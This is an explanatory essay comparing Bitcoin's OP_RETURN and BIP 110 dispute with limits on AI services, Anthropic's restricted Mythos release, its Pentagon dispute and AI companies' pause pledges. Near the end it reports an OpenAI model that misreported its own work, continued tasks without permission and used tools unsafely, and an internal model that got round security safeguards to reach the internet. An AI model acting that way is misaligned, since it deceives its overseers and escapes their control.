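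Other users disguised data as payments. Poinsot gives the example of Clementine, a system for moving bitcoin to and from another network, whose developers stored some of its data in outputs that nobody could spend. A program that has to record 144 bytes can put 80 in an OP_RETURN output and the other 64 in two fake addresses of 32 bytes each. Nodes keep a list of unspent coins in fast storage. They can leave the OP_RETURN output off this list, but they cannot detect that the fake addresses are unspendable, so those two entries stay on it indefinitely.

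Miners were also willing to ignore default settings. In May 2025 the mining pools Antpool, F2Pool and SpiderPool announced a partnership with Bitlayer, a Bitcoin finance project, to mine transactions that ordinary nodes would not pass on. Strnad (2025), in *Non-confiscatory Transaction Weight Limit*, thought the deal probably concerned a different default, which caps a whole transaction at 400,000 units of block space. The deal is therefore only indirect evidence about OP_RETURN, but it fits the prediction that operators will bypass a default when they can profit by it.

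### Why Bitcoin Core raised the default

In April 2025, Poinsot proposed dropping the OP_RETURN limit. He argued that the limit failed to keep data off the chain and pushed people towards more harmful methods, such as fake addresses. Private deals with miners strengthen the case for dropping it, because small miners cannot earn fees from transactions they never see.

The argument about harm is stronger than the one about failure. A limit that people can get around may still reduce how often they do what it restricts, and Poinsot's examples do not show how much more data people would have stored without it. But inscriptions already gave them a cheaper way to store large files, so the limit was probably preventing little.

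The developer instagibbs (2025) submitted the code for the change in May, in *policy*. The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* reported that Bitcoin Core's developers accepted it in June. They released it in version 30 on 12 October. The new default was 100,000 bytes, which Bitcoin Core (2025) said "effectively uncaps the limit". Each byte counts as four units, so that much data would fill the 400,000 units that a transaction may occupy by default.

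Operators could still choose an 83-byte limit, but instagibbs advised against it and marked the option as deprecated, meaning developers might later remove it. Version 30 also dropped the rule of one OP_RETURN output per transaction, so the 83-byte limit now applied to the combined size of several outputs. In *More comprehensive datacarrier configuration*, a contributor proposed an extra setting to let operators reproduce the old policy exactly.

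### The objections and the growth of Bitcoin Knots

Some opponents worried that people might store illegal material on the chain. In *Revert OP_RETURN Policy Changes in Bitcoin Core v0.30*, a contributor warned that this could cause legal trouble for anyone running a node.

Ohm's main objection is that, as with larger blocks, node operators bear the cost of a stored file while a miner collects the fee.

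However, the limit on block weight keeps that burden from growing without end. A block full of OP_RETURN data holds at most about 1 MB, while a block full of inscriptions can approach 4 MB, so switching from inscriptions to OP_RETURN would slow the chain's growth. Ohm's stronger argument is that data competes with payments for space, which raises fees for people who use bitcoin as money.

Many opponents switched to Bitcoin Knots, rival node software that Luke Dashjr maintains and that kept a strict limit. Knots ran on 18% to 20% of nodes, according to the request to undo the change. Particle News' *Bitcoin Core v30 released with expanded OP_RETURN defaults* cited a count of 21.48%.

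That was a large share for a rival program, but it could not keep data from reaching miners. A node normally opens eight connections for passing on transactions. If a fifth of nodes are strict and the connections are random, the chance that all eight lead to strict nodes is 0.2⁸, or less than three in a million. Even if four fifths were strict, the chance would be only 17%, and a determined sender could look for tolerant nodes or send the data directly to a miner.

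Knots also did little to address the legal concern. Once a miner had put a file in a block, a Knots node had to download and accept that block like any other node, or stop following the chain. Keeping such files out altogether required a consensus rule.

### BIP 110's temporary limit

Ohm drafted such a rule on 24 October 2025, twelve days after version 30 came out, and credited Dashjr with the original draft. The proposal, BIP 110, was a soft fork that would last 52,416 blocks, or about a year. It had seven technical rules, which together did the following:

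- They restored the 83-byte limit on OP_RETURN outputs and capped other new output scripts at 34 bytes.
- They capped most single pieces of data at 256 bytes.
- They banned the conditional instructions that inscriptions use, within the newer type of script called Taproot.
- They limited the proof that accompanies a Taproot script to 257 bytes, enough for a set of 128 alternative scripts.
- They closed off three features reserved for future upgrades.

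Coins that existed before the rules took effect would be exempt.

Ohm chose a limit of 256 bytes because modern compression can shrink an image to 300 to 400 bytes. Under BIP 110, someone storing a 10,000-byte file would have to split it into at least 40 pieces and rely on other software to reassemble them. Ohm concedes that determined users could still store files this way, and presents the extra cost and effort partly as a message that they are unwelcome. Black, in the critical opinion piece *The Bitcoin Softfork That Tried to Police “Junk Data”*, points to the underlying difficulty that the same data can have more than one meaning. A node can measure the length of a string of bytes but has no way to check whether its owner regards it as a picture.

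Ohm accepted that the restrictions might delay BitVM, a way of building more complex contracts on Bitcoin, and that in unlikely cases they could freeze money. For example, someone might have signed a payment in advance that relied on a banned instruction and have no other way to spend the coins. The exemption would not help if the coins entered the chain after activation.

Early activation required 1,109 of 2,016 blocks (55%) to signal support, compared with 95% for SegWit. Ohm defended the lower threshold by saying that the matter was urgent and the rules would expire. Miners' support could only make the rules start earlier, because the proposal did not lapse if too few miners signalled. From block 961,632, nodes running BIP 110 would reject every block that did not signal for it, and the data limits would start by block 965,664, around 1 September 2026.

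In *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork, implemented as a modified BIP9 temporary deployment*, Ohm, writing as dathonohm (2025), called this "BIP8/148-style" signalling, after the BIP 148 deadline of 2017. A modified version of Knots with the new rules came out in January 2026. In March, dathonohm (2026) offered the code to Bitcoin Core in *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)*, but Bitcoin Core did not adopt it.

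### The split of 8 August 2026

Foundry, one of the largest mining pools, asked its mining customers to vote on the proposal. Across the network, miners signalled support in only 51 of the 2,016 blocks before the deadline, or 2.53%, so little of the network's computing power backed it. Todd had predicted in *BIP 110 code review* that the nodes enforcing the proposal would most likely end up on a separate coin with little or no computing power.

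The deadline arrived on 8 August 2026 and the chain split. The next day Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking the plan as closed. In the discussion that followed, the developer Murch reported that the BIP 110 chain had gained two blocks while the main chain gained 134. One miner had produced both blocks and since announced that they were stopping.

The stalled chain could not easily recover because its mining difficulty was still set for the combined computing power of all Bitcoin miners. Dashjr later estimated that the chain had about 0.15% of that earlier power. The 2,016 blocks before the next difficulty adjustment normally take 14 days, so with so little power they would take 14 / 0.0015 ≈ 9,300 days, or about 25 years.

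Greg Tonoski, who ran a BIP 110 node, objected to closing the proposal. He estimated that 18,000 nodes were enforcing it and said he was still accepting payments. Even if his estimate was right, those nodes could not produce blocks, and few miners wanted to earn coins they could hardly sell.

BIP 110's supporters could make the same threat as BIP 148's, that old nodes would switch to their chain if it ever gathered more work. But if 2.53% of computing power had stayed with BIP 110, the chance of its chain ever catching up from six blocks behind would have been (0.0253 / 0.9747)⁶, or about three in ten billion, so miners and exchanges could safely ignore the threat.

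### The restart with a new mining algorithm

The BIP 110 chain had added eight blocks in about three weeks, a period in which Bitcoin normally adds about 3,000. To get the chain moving again, its supporters replaced Bitcoin's mining algorithm with BLAKE2b. Dashjr explains in *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)* that existing Bitcoin machines cannot mine with BLAKE2b, so new miners could take over without the old ones returning to overwhelm them. The change began at block 961,640, which had to include a newspaper headline from 30 August.

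The new software cut the expected work for the first BLAKE2b block by a factor of 2²², or about 4.2 million. This let a much smaller group of miners produce blocks, but also made the chain far easier to attack than Bitcoin.

The restarted chain has a 300 KB block size limit that will expire after a year. Tauri, a supporter, described it as a test of whether smaller blocks would encourage more people to run nodes. Dashjr had suggested the same limit for Bitcoin in 2017, when miners had no reason to accept it. He no longer needed those miners' consent on the restarted chain because they had already left it.

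By restarting this way, the supporters gave up their remaining influence over Bitcoin, because old nodes reject BLAKE2b blocks no matter how much work went into them. The change was a hard fork, as Dashjr's own draft states, so even people who had run BIP 110 nodes had to install new software or stay on a stalled chain.

Before the launch, Faridi (2026) warned in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* that the plan lacked replay protection, which stops people from copying a payment from one chain to the other. Without it, someone who sells a coin on the new chain may also lose the matching bitcoin, because the buyer can copy the payment to Bitcoin. Exchanges usually want this protection before they list a coin.

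No major exchange appears to have listed this coin, so it lacks the kind of market price that helped settle the SegWit2x dispute. The new algorithm has ended the stall, but regular blocks are not evidence of wide use, because the mining difficulty can adjust to even a small number of miners.

### Whether the majority broke the rules

Dashjr denies that his side left Bitcoin. He says BIP 110's signalling rule took effect on 8 August, so nearly all miners deliberately produced invalid blocks from then on. He calls this a "hostile hard fork" and the majority's coin "Spamcoin". Murch had already taken the opposite view in the discussion that Atack started, writing that the network had rejected the soft fork and that the coin on the minority chain was a "forkcoin".

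Murch's account fits the technical facts better. The majority's miners kept producing blocks that obeyed every rule in force on 7 August, and unchanged nodes kept accepting them. A hard fork loosens or replaces rules, and these miners did neither. Dashjr's argument works only if BIP 110 was already part of Bitcoin's rules, which was the question in dispute.

He is right that no office decides which chain is the real Bitcoin. The majority's blocks were invalid under the rules of BIP 110 nodes, just as SegWit2x blocks would have been invalid under the rules of Bitcoin Core nodes in 2017. But the same is true of blocks that break any rule someone adds to their own software. One person could run a node that rejects every block mined on a Tuesday, and that would not mean the rest of the world had left Bitcoin.

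### Why the 2017 method failed in 2026

BIP 110 copied BIP 148's method of giving miners a deadline to signal, but it had much less support.

| | SegWit and BIP 148, 2017 | BIP 110, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the change offered | More room for payments and a fix that helped payment systems outside the chain | Less room for data, for one year |
| Miners signalling for the change before the deadline | About 30% in May and early June, then all of them | 2.53% |
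| Business support | Most of the industry wanted SegWit, though large exchanges did not back BIP 148 | No major exchange |
| What miners got for agreeing | A promise of 2 MB blocks | Nothing, and possibly lower fees |
| Result | SegWit activated without a split | A split, then a stall after two blocks |

The existing rule does not always prevail in such disputes, since SegWit became a rule after eight months of deadlock. It did prevail against BIP 110 and against SegWit2x, whose organisers gave up before trying to change the block size.

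Economic backing explains all three results. Most large companies supported SegWit, as did most miners once they had a deal. Miners and companies also supported SegWit2x, but traders valued its coin far below the existing one. BIP 110 had thousands of nodes but almost no support from anyone whose acceptance would give its coin a price.

The two explanations overlap, though, because exchanges and miners usually prefer to avoid a split, and keeping the existing rules is the simplest way to do so. A new rule needs enough support to overcome this advantage. SegWit already had that support in 2017, when its backers used a deadline to get past the miners who were holding it up. Those who copied the tactic in 2026 set a deadline without having enough support for their rule.

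The case is weaker evidence on whether users or miners have the final word, since both mostly stayed with the existing rules. Biais and colleagues' coordination model and Abadi and Brunnermeier's model of users both predict BIP 110's failure. If a coin's value rises in proportion to its miners, a miner would have had to value a block on the BIP 110 side at about 39 times its market price (97.47 / 2.53) to stay there. The case could have distinguished between the models only if exchanges had backed BIP 110 while miners refused it.

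BIP 110 also shows that a rule being technically easier to tighten than to loosen can make little difference. A majority of miners could have restored the 83-byte limit without requiring every node to upgrade, but miners also collected the fees from larger data. Ethereum's miners did lower their gas limit during the attack of 2016, when slow blocks were hurting them as well. Bitcoin's miners had no comparable reason to restore the limit, because larger data mainly burdened other people.

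## Usage limits and restrictions on AI services

The economic models predict that a company will raise a limit on its own service once the limit costs the company more than it gains by keeping it. Since 2025, several companies have had to decide whether to keep such limits despite objections from customers, in one case the US military.

### Usage limits and the supply of chips

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits on Claude to an existing limit that reset every five hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) describes one weekly cap on all models together and another on Claude Opus 4, the most expensive model. Subscribers on the cheapest paid plan could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with the smaller Sonnet 4. Someone who ran Claude day and night, as the heaviest users did, would use that up in two to three days.

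Developers complained that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done, and VentureBeat asked how businesses would manage long projects. In the notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic called round-the-clock use "remarkable" and said it wanted to make such use possible.

The separate cap on Opus lasted less than three months. Anthropic dropped it on 24 November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the previous model's price. The next big change came in May 2026, when Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits alongside the SpaceX chip deal. A five-hour limit controls how fast a subscriber can work, and a weekly limit controls total use. Most subscribers never expected to reach the weekly limit, so doubling the five-hour limit probably helped more of them than doubling the weekly one would have.

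High costs can also make a company tighten access. From 20 July 2026, Anthropic varied subscribers' access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, by the price of their plan. Subscribers on more expensive plans kept the model as part of their subscription, up to set limits. ICAI's *Anthropic Revises Access Strategy for Advanced AI Models* links such changes to the computing power that advanced models need.

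OpenAI gave way faster. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT and set usage limits that many subscribers found tighter than before. A Reddit post calling the launch a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes. It described how GPT-4o, one of the older models, had helped with anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to double GPT-5 limits for subscribers to the Plus plan and let them keep GPT-4o (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Two days after that, he announced a limit of 3,000 messages a week for GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Plus subscribers had started with 200. GPT-4o was back by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

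OpenAI did not have enough chips to meet all the demand for its models, so until it got more, giving subscribers more use left less for others. Altman warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and then published an order of priority, which The Stack reported. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more total use than before GPT-5. Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models came next, up to the capacity already promised to them. Altman expected to double the company's computing capacity within about five months.

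The complaints delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o by six months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

These cases fit the prediction that companies will lift money-saving limits first, since both companies lifted such limits when cheaper models, new chips or a reallocation of existing chips made that possible. They are weak evidence about safety limits, because having more chips does not make instructions for a biological weapon less dangerous.

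### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not offer it for general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision unusual. Anthropic had never published a model's safety documentation without selling the model.

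Access to Claude Mythos Preview went to Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon offered the model to approved customers through its cloud service and gave priority to companies and volunteer programmers whose software hundreds of millions of people use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

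A shortage of chips may have made this restraint easier. Anthropic might have struggled to serve a large new model to all its customers in April, a month before it announced the SpaceX deal. But it kept the restrictions after capacity grew, which suggests the shortage was not the main reason for them.

Access then widened, though not steadily. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the sequence:

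- Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing.
- It released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.
- Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, apparently because of US export controls. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved.
- Mythos 5.1 went to a small set of vetted organisations. In September 2026 these all had to be American, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026).
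- With Mythos 5.2, released in November, security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes.

Everyone else gets Claude Fable, the more heavily safeguarded version, which Anthropic built so that it could sell Mythos-level ability widely. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that came from tasks that triggered the safeguards. If ordinary customers lose that little, they have little reason to press for the full version. Security researchers and virologists lose much more, and they are the ones who have to apply for it.

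Restricting one model also protects the public only until unrestricted models catch up. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations, but anyone with an ordinary account can now use Claude Opus 5.5. With its safeguards removed for testing, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three security and biology tests that Anthropic reports for both models. On a test of finding known software flaws, for example, it scored 81.3% against 78.3%. Only the safeguards on Opus 5.5 keep its dangerous abilities out of ordinary users' reach.

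By default, Anthropic stores vetted customers' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Some businesses object to any storage of their data, so Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors the records on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, Anthropic has relaxed the safeguard for some trusted customers by letting eligible security customers who already had an exemption from storage keep it for Mythos 5.2.

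On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced a delay in training the next model. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, only three weeks earlier, so the release pause has hurt it little so far. The pause will be harder to maintain if a rival releases a clearly better model. Anthropic also decides for itself when the filters are good enough.

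### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could press Anthropic much harder than an ordinary customer could. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human.

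In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February officials were pressing four leading AI companies to accept the term. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

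Amodei refused on the 26th, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, since he thought they might one day be vital to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

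The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the "supply chain risk" label treated Claude as a danger, while using the Act treated it as a necessity.

On 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to apply the label (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). Hegseth formally applied it on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

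#### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract, whose main clauses appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), forbids the AI to direct weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because it doesn't cover cases where no such rule applies. OpenAI relied more on its technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, under safeguards it could update, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable network connection.

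OpenAI ended up close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. An amendment on 2 March barred deliberate tracking of Americans, including tracking with personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. OpenAI also asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms, and opposed the label on Anthropic.

Google conceded more in April. It accepted all lawful uses and agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asked, whereas OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Staff protests in 2018 had made the company give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time management did not back down (Fortune, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified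 work with six other new or existing suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026)).

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI on looser terms. It may have contributed to the stricter wording in OpenAI's contract, since Amodei had just made the purchase of personal data a public issue. But the Google deal shows that the stricter wording did not become standard.

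#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the broader measures in late March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with a supplier it called a saboteur (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The order did not require anyone to buy Claude, so the military could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)).

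The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reviewed the other label, which was issued under a 2018 law on the security of government technology. In April it refused to suspend the label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one.

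The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) bears directly on capability ceilings. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An argument over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that good motives made no difference. Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely, but the majority answered that every new version would carry restrictions chosen by the company, and that the military could not use old versions forever.

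Almost any supplier that trains its model to refuse some requests has the same power, including OpenAI with its updatable safeguards. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, a company negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider the risk of being labeled as well as the loss of a contract.

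Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but the D.C. Circuit held that that ruling did not control the label under the 2018 law.

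The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. The phase-out finished later than planned because Claude was part of so many systems, including a Palantir platform for analysing intelligence, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting. OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over much of the work.

#### How much the refusal cost

Anthropic kept both limits, and its customer avoided them by moving to other suppliers. This seems to be only weak evidence against the prediction that a company will give up a costly limit, because the direct cost was modest. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $14 billion in February 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, also assured customers that the label covered only Claude's use as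 a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Refusing also brought some benefits, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend.

Anthropic could not have known that the damage would be limited. Trump had ordered a government-wide ban, and a broad reading of the label could have forced military contractors to drop Claude altogether. The company therefore accepted a serious risk to keep the two prohibitions. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same decision. The case also doesn't show what Anthropic would do if half its revenue were at stake.

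### Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s

By October 2025, several families had sued Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, over harm to their children. One plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. That October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and it introduced age checks to identify minors who claimed to be adults.

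The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the ban affected fewer than two million people. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive, expected some of them to leave. The number of users affected is a poor guide to lost revenue, because teenagers may have paid less than adults or spent more time on the service. Teenagers could also keep chatting by passing as adults or moving to a less strict competitor.

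This case also differs because Character.AI had a financial reason to adopt the limit. It gave up users, but keeping teenagers in open-ended chat would have exposed it to more lawsuits and to regulators who were already investigating companion chatbots. The race models suggest that liability can create this kind of incentive.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than eleven months after the ban took full effect. This timing does not show that the ban caused the bankruptcy, and the company was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

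Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two state attorneys general had already objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. Excluding those accounts protects the teenagers who had them, but it does not by itself commit the buyer to refusing new teenage users. The buyer will have to decide whether the legal risk still outweighs the profit from a larger audience.

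### Changes that outsiders cannot see

| Limit | Who wanted it gone, and what they did | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's separate weekly cap on Opus | Developers complained, and Anthropic wanted to sell more | 88 days | Raised |
| OpenAI's first cap on GPT-5's reasoning mode | Subscribers protested online | Three days | Raised |
| Restricted access to Mythos | Security teams and scientists sought access | Since April 2026 | Raised in steps for vetted users, kept for the public |
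| Anthropic's two military prohibitions | The Pentagon threatened and blacklisted the company, then switched suppliers | Still in force | Kept by Anthropic, abandoned by the Pentagon |
| Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s | Some teenagers objected or left | Since November 2025 | Kept up to the sale |

Five cases are too few to show a reliable pattern, and three come from one company, Anthropic. It publishes a lot about its restrictions and presents itself as unusually careful, so other companies may behave differently. Companies also choose which changes to announce, and they have more reason to publicise a safeguard they kept than one they weakened.

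Some loosening of limits has become public only by accident or through a dispute. When OpenAI defended its Pentagon contract, it wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work, without naming them. Google's promise to adjust its settings became public because The Information reported it. Because Anthropic went to court, a judge's opinion records that Claude's restrictions had blocked government tasks more than once.

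A company can also weaken a limit without changing any published rule. Suppose a filter blocks a question when it estimates at least a 10% chance that the answer would help someone do harm. Raising that threshold to 20% would let riskier questions through. Anyone who runs a Bitcoin node can find the block size limit in the software and check every block against it, but customers of an AI service usually can't see the filter's threshold or tell when it has changed.

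## AI companies' pledges to pause or delay

Several AI companies have published promises to hold back models that become too dangerous. Anyone can compare successive versions of these promises, whereas customers cannot see when a company changes a filter's threshold. However, only the company that made the promise can enforce it.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much harm they could do and required certain protections at each level. Anthropic said that if its models improved faster than its protections, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before using it.

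In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that one more unprotected model adds little risk when the world already has one. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

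The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, so it released the model with the next level's protections. Those protections were ready in time, so Anthropic could release the model without breaking its promise.

On 24 February 2026, a third version of the policy dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and it separately listed measures that it thought the whole industry should take but that it would not take alone. It still promised to delay development, but only if it had a significant lead over its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

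Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors went ahead. The company also gave practical reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not turned the thresholds into law, and a company probably could not provide the security required at the highest levels without a government's help.

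Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said in the same article that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's best argument is the one about security, because a company shouldn't promise something it cannot do. Its argument about tests is weaker, because the 2023 policy required Anthropic to hold back if it could not show that its protections were adequate. Dropping that rule because tests are unclear would treat not knowing whether a model is dangerous as a reason to carry on.

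### Exceptions for careless rivals

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also made their promises depend on what other companies do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protections "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, provided that it

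- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk
- announces the change
- keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

| Policy | Main promise | When the company may do less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if protections fall behind | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
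| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same | Also if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended protections at each danger threshold | If other developers do not adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before the release of high-risk models | If a rival releases one without them, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk reports, and a delay if it is clearly ahead and the risk is significant | Once it no longer has the lead |

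OpenAI's exception is the hardest to misuse, but it still lets companies lower their safeguards nearly to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose a careless rival's safeguards score 2 out of 10 and those of five other companies score 8. Each of the five could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival's model leads to 100 attempted attacks a year and each of the five adds 4, each can call its own contribution negligible, even though together they add 20.

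The economic models predict that rival companies will abandon parallel promises in quick succession after one important competitor defects. These three companies acted before any defection, and the expectation of one seems to have been enough to prompt them. By April 2025 all three had written down what they would do if a competitor defected, and ten months later Anthropic removed its commitment altogether.

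### The model that OpenAI shelved

Companies have nonetheless held models back. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

 

The new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

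OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a finished, more capable product. But customers also dislike an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so the safety standard partly matched OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a little longer for an upgrade. A harder case would be a model that worked perfectly for paying customers and was dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

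OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its promise to make such a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the delay as a first step towards rules that he wants governments to impose on every developer. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment (how well they follow human intentions) and to protect the model's parameters from theft. No incident had forced the decision.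 The delay was in addition to the pause on general releases that Eadicicco (2026) described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Under the other delay, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require a delay of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models builds the next with less and less human involvement.

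He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

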